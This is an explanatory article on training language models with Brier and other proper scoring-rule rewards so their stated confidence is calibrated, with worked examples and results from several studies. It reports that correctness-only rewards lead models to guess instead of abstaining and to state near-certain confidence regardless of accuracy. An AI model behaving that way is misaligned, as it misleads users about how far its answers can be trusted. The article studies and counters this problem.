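# Brier scores as a training reward for language models

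## Why models rewarded only for right answers become overconfident

A language model can state the probability that its answer is right. The Brier score measures how good that probability was by taking the squared difference between it and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Glenn Brier published the score in 1950 as a way to check weather forecasts. More recently, researchers have used it to train language models, giving a smaller reward the further the stated probability is from the outcome.

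Brier rewards are needed because the reward developers ordinarily use gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of how much confidence the model expressed. A model whose answer has a 30% chance of being right therefore gets the same reward when it is right as a model whose answer has a 95% chance, and both get 0 when they are wrong. If the first model replies that it doesn't know, it also gets 0, whereas guessing gets it 0.3 on average. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected reward than admitting uncertainty in this way.

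### Training on checkable answers

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs and updating its weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The usual form for models that reason before they answer is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses only questions whose answers a program can check. In a round of training, the model is given a question, such as a competition maths problem with a known solution, and writes several attempts, each with its own reasoning and final answer. The attempts differ because the model draws each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from a probability distribution. A checker then gives each attempt a correctness label, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. For maths, the checker can compare the final answer with the reference answer; *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025)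 also lists code compilers, equation solvers and theorem provers as checkers. In the plain version of the method, the label is the reward used to update the weights, called the correctness reward.

Most work on stated confidence uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) for that update. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question, often eight. It calculates each answer's "advantage" by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update then makes every token of an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

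If two of eight answers are right, for example, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. "I don't know" counts as a wrong answer here, so the update makes it less likely, just like the other wrong answers.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature* in 2026, contains a short proof that if a grader gives only 1 or 0, and always gives 0 for abstaining, then abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the model believes. This is because some answer always has a chance above zero of scoring 1. The proof concerns benchmark scores, but the same arithmetic applies to a correctness reward. The paper also reports results on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini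 got 16.0% right, 20.8% wrong and declined the rest. Accuracy alone ranks o4-mini higher, even though it gave over three times as many wrong answers. One remedy is to give partial credit for abstaining. If "I don't know" earns 0.75, guessing is worthwhile only above a 75% chance of being right. However, this only teaches a model to judge whether its chance of being right is above or below a single threshold, which is much less informative than a probability.

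Rewarding only right answers seems to push models towards guessing. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), a position paper, reports that refusals often drop sharply after this kind of training. In the paper's own comparison, the more strongly trained models attempted far more factual questions.

### Calibration, and how to measure it

Answering every question would do less harm if the model also stated accurately how likely each answer was to be right. A model's stated confidence is the probability, between 0 and 1, that it gives for its own answer being right. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with confidence 0.7 are right. Calibration is usually measured by the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one groups the answers by stated confidence,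 takes the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its share of the answers.

Here is the calculation for ten invented answers, four of them right:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
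| 0.2 | 2 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| **All** | **10** | **4** | **0.40** | | **ECE = 0.27** |

Every group is overconfident, so the model does badly on ECE. Its stated confidence is still informative, because answers at 0.9 are right more often than answers at 0.6, which are right more often than answers at 0.2. AUROC measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. Four right and six wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 14 pairs, the two tie in 8, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 2. AUROC is therefore (14 + 4) / 24 = 0.75, compared with 0.5 on average if confidence were assigned at random.

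If the model now states 0.4 for all ten answers, they form one group with an accuracy of 0.4, so ECE drops to zero. But every pair of answers is tied, so AUROC falls to 0.5. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence can't distinguish good answers from bad ones. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) give the same warning about constant confidence in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. Papers in this field report both ECE and AUROC because of this problem.

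### What a correctness reward does to the stated number

Suppose the model writes its answer first and its stated confidence afterwards. By the time it reaches the number, the answer is already there and its correctness label z is settled. Write h for everything the model has written so far, b for the group average that GRPO subtracts, and π(c | h) for the probability that the model goes on to write the confidence c. Averaged over the numbers it might write, the push that the update gives to the choice of number is

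E[(z − b) · ∇ log π(c | h)] = (z − b) · E[∇ log π(c | h)] = 0.

The factor (z − b) does not depend on c, so it can be taken out of the average. The remaining average is zero because the probabilities of all possible numbers always add up to 1, so raising one lowers others. GRPO's division by the standard deviation does not change this result, since the standard deviation also depends only on the labels.

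A single update does slightly change the model's stated confidence. As Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, all tokens of an answer share one advantage, so whatever confidence number follows a right answer becomes more likely. But the update reinforces 0.30 as much as it would 0.95, and over many updates these effects cancel out. Nothing in the reward moves the stated confidence towards the true chance of being right.

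In some experiments, the model never states its confidence during training. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, for example, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) did not ask the model trained only for correctness to state its confidence until test time.

A reward that ignores stated confidence can still change it as a side effect, because the same weights produce the reasoning, the answer and the confidence. The model's stated confidence before this training therefore matters a lot, and it is already high. Wang and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from three off-the-shelf models (Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B) on a set of maths problems, and fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 0.5. The wrong answers clustered at the same few high values as the right ones.

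### What happens to confidence during training

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on maths problems using GRPO and a correctness reward. During training, they tracked its confidence on the 2024 AIME, an American competition exam. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so the model's confidence also differed less between answers.

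The figure probably measures the probability that the model assigns to the text it generates, not the confidence it states. The paper uses both measures, and the overconfidence scores reported with the rise (0.312 before training, 0.362 after) match its results for the first. The rise therefore most likely reflects a stronger tendency to produce one particular text, which is different from a claim about being right.

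Ma and colleagues attribute this rise to the correctness reward, which is highest when a model puts all its probability on right answers and gives no credit for keeping alternatives open. They also claim that any optimal model puts all its probability on a single text. Their proof shows only that such a model can be optimal, because a model that spreads its probability over several right texts earns the same reward.

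Four papers give figures on stated confidence from before and after training with a correctness reward alone. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. The other three used Qwen3-8B and maths problems. The last column is the sum of accuracy and ECE, calculated before rounding. The average stated confidence cannot exceed this sum, and equals it if no group of answers is underconfident, which is probably nearly true for these models.

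| Study and test | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy + ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | 39.7% → 63.0% | 0.53 → 0.37 | 0.54 → 0.50 | 0.93 → 1.00 |
| Damani and colleagues, six other datasets | 53.3% → 53.9% | 0.40 → 0.46 | 0.54 → 0.50 | 0.93 → 1.00 |
| Wang and colleagues, maths | 59.3% → 64.2% | 0.34 → 0.32 | 0.72 → 0.73 | 0.94 → 0.96 |
| Wang and colleagues, general reasoning | 45.4% → 43.9% | 0.47 → 0.52 | 0.66 → 0.64 | 0.92 → 0.95 |
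| Ma and colleagues, maths | 46.4% → 57.4% | 0.44 → 0.37 | 0.61 → 0.53 | 0.90 → 0.95 |
| Fan and colleagues, maths | 43.9% → 70.6% | 0.47 → 0.20 | 0.64 → 0.78 | 0.91 → 0.91 |

The table shows that ECE fell in all four studies on the kind of question used in training, and more than halved in the one by Fan and colleagues, but the last column never falls. This differs somewhat from what Isha Puri, a lead author of the HotpotQA study, said of its result in MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*: "The models become more capable and more overconfident at the same time." Most likely, stated confidence stayed at 0.9 or higher throughout and accuracy rose toward it, so the gap between them shrank without the model learning anything about its own errors. Ma and colleagues also note that ECE can fall trivially as accuracy improves.

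On unfamiliar questions, accuracy barely changed, so it did not help lower ECE, which rose by 0.06 on the six other datasets of Damani and colleagues and by about 0.05 on the general-reasoning tests of Wang and colleagues. But when Fan and colleagues trained on code and tested on maths, accuracy rose to 56.4% and ECE fell to 0.335, and the two again summed to about 0.90.

The HotpotQA row shows the problem most starkly. Its accuracy of 63%, ECE of 0.37 and AUROC of 0.50 are what we would expect if the model claimed to be about 100% sure every time. There was reason for doubt in the training data, since Damani and colleagues had removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the training questions.

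AUROC rose in some studies and fell in others, which is consistent with the reward not constraining it. In Fan and colleagues' maths experiment, AUROC after correctness-only training had a margin of ±0.062 over three training runs, compared with ±0.009 for a model whose reward also scored its stated confidence.

### What a Brier reward needs

Correcting this requires a reward that depends on the stated confidence, such as one with a Brier penalty. If an answer is wrong, the penalty is 0.9025 for a stated confidence of 0.95 and 0.09 for 0.30. If it is right, the penalties are 0.0025 and 0.49. On average, the penalty is lowest when the stated confidence equals the probability that the answer is right. The penalty also favors stating each group's true accuracy over giving every answer the same confidence. For the ten invented answers above, the average Brier score is 0.261 with the original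 overconfident numbers, 0.240 with 0.4 for every answer, and 0.187 if the model keeps its three groups but states each group's true accuracy.

Even when the reward is a proper scoring rule, the training method can make a model overconfident. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether switching off a gene would have a strong effect in a cell, with a reward based on the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result. Under GRPO the model became badly overconfident, with an ECE of 0.29. When they removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, ECE fell to 0.04.

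A Brier reward needs two inputs, a probability from the model and a correctness label from outside it. Training must ask the model for a probability, and the model must at least sometimes give numbers other than 0.95. The label can come from a reference answer, a test suite for code, or the known outcome of an event.

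## Scoring rules that reward honest probabilities, 1950 to 2007

Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau when meteorologists had already been arguing for more than half a century about how to grade forecasts. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) recounts one early dispute, which began in 1884 when J. P. Finley reported that more than 95% of his experimental tornado forecasts had been correct. This figure included every correct forecast of "no tornado". Because tornadoes are rare, a forecaster who never predicts one is also right almost every time.

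Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, described how grading systems can encourage "hedging" or "playing the system". A forecaster may predict something he doesn't expect because it is often easier to work out which forecast will score well than what the weather will do. Brier doubted that any grading system could avoid this completely, but he thought one could for forecasts stated as probabilities.

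W. E. Cooke began attaching rough probabilities to forecasts in Western Australia in 1905, according to Border's lecture notes, *Convexity and incentive design*. An American critic, E. B. Garriott, objected that the public wanted forecasts "expressed concisely and in unequivocal terms".

### Brier's formula

In Brier's scheme, the forecaster gives a probability to each possible kind of weather. The score is

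P = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ (fᵢⱼ − Eᵢⱼ)²

where n is the number of occasions, fᵢⱼ is the forecast probability of weather j on occasion i, and Eᵢⱼ is 1 if that weather occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

If the only possibilities are rain and no rain, the two squared errors are always equal. A forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.7 gives no rain 0.3, and if it rains, both numbers are off by 0.3. Brier added both squared errors, so his score runs from 0 to 2. The usual version today uses only one, (q − z)², where q is the stated probability and z is the outcome, so it runs from 0 to 1.

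Brier's example used ten real forecasts, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. The forecasts scored 0.19, or 0.095 on today's scale. A forecaster who couldn't tell which occasions were more likely to have rain would have done best by giving rain a probability of 0.3 every time, which scores 0.42 (0.21 today). Brier also wrote that a forecaster "is fooling nobody but himself" if he hopes to beat the system by writing down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them.

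### Why the honest report is best

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p, and reports q. The expected Brier score is

E[(q − z)²] = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²
= p − 2pq + q²
= p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term of the last line doesn't depend on the report. The second is zero if q = p and positive otherwise, so the honest report has a lower expected score than any other.

For example, if p = 0.7:

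| Report | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't | Expected score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

If an event has a 70% chance of happening, forecasting 0.5 instead of 0.7 worsens the Brier score by 0.04 on average, and forecasting 1 worsens it by 0.09. A forecast of 1 gets the best possible score 70% of the time, but the penalty in the other 30% of cases outweighs the gain.

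Small errors in a reported probability barely raise the expected Brier score. If the true probability is 0.70, reporting 0.75 adds only 0.0025 on average. On a single forecast, reporting 0.75 instead of 0.70 lowers the score by 0.0275 if the event happens and raises it by 0.0725 if it doesn't. The average difference would take about 1,300 forecasts to reach two standard errors. A Brier reward therefore corrects large errors in confidence much more readily than small ones.

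The proof doesn't require p to be a belief. It can also be the frequency with which the event happens on occasions that look the same to the forecaster, and the same algebra then shows that reporting this frequency gives the lowest average score. Brier stated this version, for a forecaster who says the same thing every time. It is also the more useful version for language models, since it avoids the question of whether they have beliefs. (Border finds Brier's argument hard to follow, and credits the statistician I. J. Good with proving soon afterwards that a logarithmic score has the same property.)

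A scoring rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the term to Winkler and Murphy in 1968 and the idea to Good in 1952. A rule that gives the same score whatever the forecaster says is proper but not strictly proper, and gives the forecaster no reason to be honest. Once the model has written an answer, the correctness reward is proper only in this sense, because it ignores the stated confidence.

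### Why absolute error fails

It may seem simpler to skip the squaring and penalise the plain distance between the report and the outcome. The expected penalty is then

E|q − z| = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + (1 − 2p)q.

The expected penalty is a straight line in q, so the best report is at one end. The best report is 1 if p is above 0.5, because the line slopes down, and 0 if p is below 0.5. With p = 0.7, reports of 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0 have expected penalties of 0.50, 0.42 and 0.30, so the forecaster does best by claiming certainty.

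The median minimises average absolute error, while the mean minimises average squared error. For a list of zeros and ones, the mean is the frequency of ones, but the median is whichever value is more common, so absolute error rewards forecasting zero or one instead of the frequency. Gneiting and Raftery discuss the same defect in the "linear score", which equals the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and note that it is improper despite its intuitive appeal.

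Absolute error has nevertheless been used to train language models. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, point out that Ma and colleagues penalise the absolute difference between a model's confidence and a smoothed measure of its accuracy, and that this penalty isn't a proper scoring rule. The smoothing probably reduces the harm, because if the target is an average over many answers, its median is usually close to the true accuracy rather than 0 or 1.

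### The logarithmic and spherical scores

The Brier score is one of many strictly proper rules. The logarithmic score, another such rule, is ln q if the event happens and ln(1 − q) if it doesn't, where q is the forecaster's probability for the event. The expected reward is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope, p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), is zero only at q = p.

The spherical score divides the probability given to what happened by √(q² + (1 − q)²), where q is the reported probability of the event. It rewards honesty because the expected reward is highest when q equals p, the probability the forecaster believes. The belief can be drawn as an arrow from the origin to the point (p, 1 − p), and the report as an arrow to (q, 1 − q). The expected reward is the length of the belief arrow's projection onto the line through the report arrow. This length is greatest when the arrows point the same way, which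 requires q = p because the coordinates of each point add up to 1.

The rules differ most in how they treat confident mistakes. The table gives the penalty for a forecast that proves wrong, measured from the best score possible under each rule:

| Probability given to an event that didn't happen | Brier | Spherical | Logarithmic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 2.30 |
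| 0.99 | 0.980 | 0.990 | 4.61 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 6.91 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | infinite |

The Brier score penalizes a wrong forecast of 0.99 about four times as much as a wrong forecast of 0.5, and the logarithmic score penalizes it nearly seven times as much. Raising the wrong forecast from 0.99 to 0.999 adds only 0.018 to the Brier penalty but 2.3 to the logarithmic one.

The choice of scoring rule affects how much a forecaster loses by exaggerating. Under the Brier score, someone who believes 0.5 and reports 0.59 loses 0.0081 on average compared with reporting honestly, and so does someone who believes 0.9 and reports 0.99. Under the logarithmic score, the second forecaster loses almost nine times as much as the first. There is a good argument for penalizing the second exaggeration more, because it reports a one-in-ten chance of failure as one in a hundred.

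The logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. One wrong answer with a stated confidence of 1 would outweigh all the other rewards in a training batch, so anyone training with this score has to cap the penalty or forbid reports of exactly 0 and 1. The Brier score needs neither restriction, but it gives a model very little incentive to distinguish 0.99 from 0.999.

With three or more possible outcomes, the Brier score, unlike the logarithmic score, also depends on how a forecaster divides probability among the outcomes that didn't happen. Suppose two forecasters both give 0.6 to the outcome that occurs, but one puts the remaining 0.4 on a single alternative and the other splits it equally between two. The logarithmic score is the same for both, but on Brier's original scale the first scores 0.32 and the second 0.24.

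### Every proper rule comes from a convex curve

One theorem applies to all of these rules. Let G(p) be the expected reward of a forecaster who believes an event has probability p and reports p. If the reward is the negative Brier score, G(p) = −p(1 − p), which falls from 0 at p = 0 to −0.25 at p = 0.5 and rises back to 0 at p = 1.

Once the forecaster has reported q, only two rewards are possible, one if the event happens and one if it doesn't. The expected reward is therefore a straight line in p, running from the second reward at p = 0 to the first at p = 1. The line meets the curve at p = q, where the report is honest. If the rule is strictly proper, the line must be below the curve everywhere else, since otherwise someone with a different belief could do at least as well by reporting q. A curve that lies above all its tangent lines in this way is strictly convex.

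The argument also works in reverse. Take any strictly convex curve and let the forecaster choose a tangent by reporting q. Pay the height of the tangent at p = 1 if the event happens, and its height at p = 0 if it doesn't. Then

expected reward = G(q) + (p − q)G′(q) ≤ G(p),

with equality only if q = p. Here G′(q) is the slope of the curve at q. For the Brier curve and a report of 0.7, the height is −0.21 and the slope is 0.4, so the tangent reaches −0.09 at p = 1 and −0.49 at p = 0. These are the two Brier penalties for a report of 0.7.

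John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, stated the theorem in 1956. McCarthy (1981) recalled in a letter to the economist Martin Shubik that he had been asking how to pay a weatherman to get him to reveal his actual probabilities. The mathematician Andrew Gleason found an error in the case of two kinds of weather, but by then McCarthy "had lost interest". Border notes that McCarthy gave no proof, and that Hendrickson and Buehler (1971) supplied one in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters*. The statistician Leonard Savage also published a version in 1971. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), a review, credits Gneiting and Raftery with the complete version for general outcomes, in the 2007 journal article that grew out of their 2005 report.

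Savage also found that under most proper rules, a forecaster who believes 0.7 and reports 0.9 loses a different amount of expected score from one who believes 0.9 and reports 0.7. Only the Brier score and rescaled versions of it make the two losses equal for every pair of probabilities.

Gneiting and Raftery also compare the rules by the decisions people will base on the forecast, an approach they take from work by Mark Schervish in 1989. Suppose a farmer covers the crops if the stated chance of frost is above some threshold t. Covering them needlessly causes a loss of t, and leaving them exposed to frost causes a loss of 1 − t, so covering is worthwhile if the true chance is above t. If farmers' thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their average loss from relying on the forecast is exactly half its Brier score. The logarithmic score corresponds to giving extra weight to thresholds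 near 0 and 1. A scheme with a single threshold, such as partial credit for "I don't know", puts all the weight on that threshold, so it isn't strictly proper.

### The Brier score rewards knowledge as well as calibration

In "Measures of the value of information", McCarthy also wanted the weatherman to have a reason to investigate the weather before reporting, which convexity provides. A forecaster who can only say 0.5 expects a Brier score of 0.25. If research would move the forecast to either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability, the expected score falls to 0.16.

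In 1973 Allan Murphy, the meteorologist who later wrote about Finley, showed how to separate this benefit from calibration in a set of past forecasts. Put all forecasts with the same stated probability f into one group, and let o be the frequency of the event in that group. By the same algebra as in the proof above, the group's average Brier score is o(1 − o) + (f − o)². Averaging over the groups, weighted by size, gives

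Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the average of (f − o)². Despite its name, it measures miscalibration, so lower is better. Resolution is the average of (o − ō)², where ō is the event's frequency over all forecasts. It measures how well the groups separate likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty is ō(1 − ō), the score of a forecaster who always reports ō.

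The ten invented answers from the previous section make a small example. Four of the ten were right, so uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The group at 0.9, with three of five right, adds 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.045 to reliability and 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4)² = 0.020 to resolution. Doing the same for the other groups gives the first row below:

| What the model states | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
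| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original overconfident numbers | 0.074 | 0.053 | 0.240 | 0.261 |
| 0.4 for every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| Each group's true accuracy | 0 | 0.053 | 0.240 | 0.187 |
| 1 for right answers, 0 for wrong ones | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0 |

The last three rows all show perfect calibration, with an ECE of zero, but their Brier scores range from 0.240 down to 0. A model trained on the Brier score can therefore keep improving after it becomes calibrated, by getting better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

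A forecaster beats the constant report only if resolution is larger than reliability, and in the first row it is not. Brier's ten rain forecasts scored 0.095, well below the constant report's 0.21.

Brier's forecasters were overconfident too. In a longer series of 85 forecasts, it rained only about half the time when they had given rain a probability of 0.8 or more. He recommended that they adjust their scale, but added that matching the observed frequencies doesn't by itself make forecasts useful. He thought the most useful forecasts were generally those near 0 or 1.

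### Scoring students on their probabilities

Psychologists applied the same idea to exams, where students predict whether their own answers are right. This is much closer to what a language model does when it states its confidence. Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966), in *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures*, looked for scoring systems under which a student gets the best expected score only by giving honest probabilities. For questions with two possible answers, they worked out exactly which systems have this property and gave a method for producing an almost unlimited number of them.

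Their practical concern was guessing. Shuford explained in *How to Shorten a Test and Increase Its Reliability and Validity*, a report for the US Air Force, that an ordinary test score depends partly on whether a student is willing to guess. A student who can rule out three of five options has an even chance of guessing correctly and getting full marks. Shuford calculated how much guessing reduces a test's reliability. If ability is spread evenly across the students, his formula gives a correlation of 0.33 between two single-question tests when nobody guesses, and 0.11 when everyone guesses on the questions they don't know, with an even chance of success. With probability scoring, a student could instead earn anything from −1 to +1 on each question, depending on their confidence.

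The second half of the 1966 paper deals with students who write their own answers. A proper scoring rule has a loophole here, because a student can write something absurd, give it a probability of 0, and get a perfect Brier score. Shuford and colleagues showed that a "minor modification" of the scoring system is enough to handle such answers. According to Tan and colleagues, the student may offer several answers, each with a probability, and earns a constant extra reward if the right one is among them. With only one answer allowed, this becomes a reward for being right plus a score for the stated confidence, the same combination that researchers began using to train language models in 2025.

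### What the proof assumes

The proof that honesty is best assumes that forecasters maximise their expected score, but people often don't. Suppose someone receives 1 minus the Brier score in money, and values money by its square root, so that each extra unit matters less than the one before. If they believe the event has a 0.7 probability, they do best by reporting about 0.65, which lowers their expected payment slightly but gives them a larger payment if the event doesn't happen.

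Rescaling the score can cause similar trouble. Meteorologists often report "skill scores", which measure a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast as a fraction of the largest improvement possible. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even if the underlying score is proper, because they divide by the reference forecast's score, which also depends on the outcome. In the extreme case of a single forecast, with a reference forecast of 0.2, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.5 maximises the expected Brier skill score by reporting about 0.06. Murphy showed in 1973 that the benefit of hedging fades as the number of independent forecasts grows. GRPO also rescales by an amount that depends on the outcomes when it divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards, which helps to explain why Bereket and Leskovec got much better calibration when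 they removed that step.

The proof also treats p as fixed, so the forecaster must be unable to affect the outcome. This is true of rain, but a published forecast of a bank run might help to cause one. A language model has much more direct control, because it writes the answer whose correctness it then predicts. In a rain forecast, the ō in Murphy's uncertainty term, ō(1 − ō), is how often it rains, which the forecaster can't change. For a language model, ō is the model's own accuracy, and the term falls to zero if every answer is wrong.

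Finally, the forecaster must gain nothing else from the report. Even a small side payment matters, because the Brier score is nearly flat around the honest report. If a client pays a bonus of 0.1 × q for a report of q because confident advice sells better, the best report moves from the honest probability p to p + 0.05, capped at 1. Any other part of a training reward that rises or falls with the stated confidence can distort that confidence in the same way.

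## Training models to state their confidence, 2022 to 2025

Researchers first used the Brier score to evaluate language models' stated confidence, and only later to train it. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) taught OpenAI's GPT-3 to state its confidence as a percentage after answering an arithmetic question. To their knowledge, no earlier work had shown a model express calibrated uncertainty about its own answers in words. They trained the model by imitation and used the Brier score only to measure the result.

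### Copying observed accuracy

A model can learn to write "Confidence: 19%" as it learns any other text, by copying examples. But a single answer is either right or wrong, so it doesn't show what the number should be. Lin and colleagues therefore divided addition and subtraction questions into narrow types, such as sums with a certain number of digits, and checked GPT-3's answers to 100 questions of each type. They used the accuracy for each type as the target confidence for all 100 answers, which produced about 10,000 examples. The answers stayed fixed, and GPT-3 learned only to predict the number that followed them.

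A target based on GPT-3's average accuracy on a type of question ignores differences between questions of that type. In the paper's example, "10 × 10 = 100" might get a low target because GPT-3 usually fails at multiplying two-digit numbers. A model that copied such targets perfectly would be well calibrated but, in Murphy's terms, would have no resolution among questions of the same type. Training the model to imitate targets also gives no credit for being close. If the target is 19%, the training loss treats 20% and 90% as equally wrong.

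The main test used questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208. GPT-3's median accuracy was 65% on these questions and 21% on the training questions, so a calibrated model had to be more confident on the test than in training. The trained model had a Brier score of 0.220, compared with 0.341 for a constant confidence fitted to the training questions. On multiplication and division questions, the two scores were about the same, at 0.155 for the model and 0.153 for the constant. Another table in the paper gives what seems to be the same method scores of 0.290 on the main test and 0.127 on multiplication and division, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

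Lin and colleagues called their approach less principled and less flexible than reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule, but they chose it because it was easier to implement with OpenAI's API.

### SaySelf: a Brier reward for the whole response

In *SaySelf*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined imitation with a Brier reward. They sampled 100 responses to each of 90,000 HotpotQA questions from Mistral-7B, the model they wanted to train, and grouped responses that were close in meaning. If a group's answer was right, one of its responses became the example to copy, and the group's share of the 100 responses, rounded to the nearest tenth, became the target confidence. GPT-4 also wrote a short explanation of what the model seemed unsure about, and the model learned to write such explanations too.

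This method gives each question its own target, but it requires nine million responses. It also drops every question that the model never got right, and all the examples it keeps have right answers. The model therefore never practises giving a low confidence to a wrong answer. Xu and colleagues observed that imitation tends to make a model's confidence too uniform, and added a round of reinforcement learning with the reward

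R = 1 − 2(z − c)²,

where z is the correctness label and c is the stated confidence. The reward runs from −1 to 1. It is the negative Brier score, doubled and shifted by a constant, so for a given answer the honest report is still the best one.

They also tried a simpler reward, +c for a right answer and −c for a wrong one. Like absolute error, this makes 0 or 1 the best report. The results below include averages over HotpotQA and five other tests:

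| Training of Mistral-7B | AUROC, HotpotQA | AUROC, six tests | Accuracy, six tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation only | 0.65 | 0.60 | 56.6% |
| Imitation, then the linear reward | 0.51 | 0.51 | 59.5% |
| Imitation, then the Brier reward | 0.72 | 0.67 | 58.4% |

The linear reward made the stated confidence almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, while the Brier reward made it more informative. On a dataset that includes unanswerable questions, the model trained with the Brier reward gave an average confidence of 0.74 when an answer existed and 0.50 when none did. This was the largest gap of any method compared.

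The paper's calibration results are harder to interpret because a low value on its measure doesn't show that a model is calibrated. The paper uses "ECE" to mean the average absolute difference between each answer's confidence and its correctness label, without grouping answers by confidence. On HotpotQA, this figure was 0.370 before training with the Brier reward and 0.356 after. But accuracy was 35.9%, so a model that stated a confidence of 0 for every answer would have scored 0.359.

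### Rewarding Doubt: confidence as a bet

In *Rewarding Doubt*, presented at ICLR in 2026, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) dropped the imitation stage and trained stated confidence by reinforcement learning alone. They compare stating a confidence to placing a bet on the answer. A high confidence is a large bet, which brings a larger reward if the answer is right and a much larger penalty if it is wrong.

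Training works as follows:

1. The model answers a question.
2. The question and answer become a fixed input, and the model writes its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10.
3. A program compares the answer with the reference answer and gives it a correctness label.
4. With q as the stated number divided by 10, the reward is ln q if the answer is right and ln(1 − q) if it is wrong.
5. The update makes confidence numbers with high rewards more likely. It uses Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older relative of GRPO, and leaves out the tokens of the answer.

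Because the scale includes 0 and 10, the logarithmic penalty could be infinite. Bani-Harouni and colleagues therefore clip q, replacing 0 with 0.001 and 1 with 0.999, so the worst possible reward is ln 0.001, or −6.91. (This follows the paper's text. The printed formula clips the wrong end for wrong answers and would still allow an infinite penalty.) They then rescale the rewards to run from −1 to 1, which doesn't change the best confidence to report.

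Before this rescaling, three of the possible bets pay:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 9 | −0.11 | −2.30 |
| 10 | −0.001 | −6.91 |

Stating a confidence of 9 instead of 5 gains 0.59 if the answer is right and loses 1.61 if it is wrong, so it raises the expected reward only if the chance of being right is above 73%. Going from 9 to 10 gains about 0.10 or loses 4.61, so the chance must be almost 98%. Under the Brier score, 95% would be enough for the same step. The clipped logarithmic reward therefore still discourages claims of certainty more strongly than a Brier reward does.

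In the main experiments, the researchers trained Llama-3-8B on trivia questions (TriviaQA) and also tested it on medical exam questions (MedQA) and everyday reasoning questions (CommonsenseQA). For QAMPARI, whose questions each have several answers, they trained a separate model that gave a confidence for every answer.

| Test | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 0.35 → 0.02 | 0.59 → 0.86 | 63.1% → 63.1% |
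| MedQA | 0.45 → 0.11 | 0.51 → 0.66 | 50.7% → 51.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.28 → 0.29 | 0.54 → 0.64 | 68.6% → 71.6% |
| QAMPARI | 0.53 → 0.08 | 0.60 → 0.69 | 25.5% → 24.8% |

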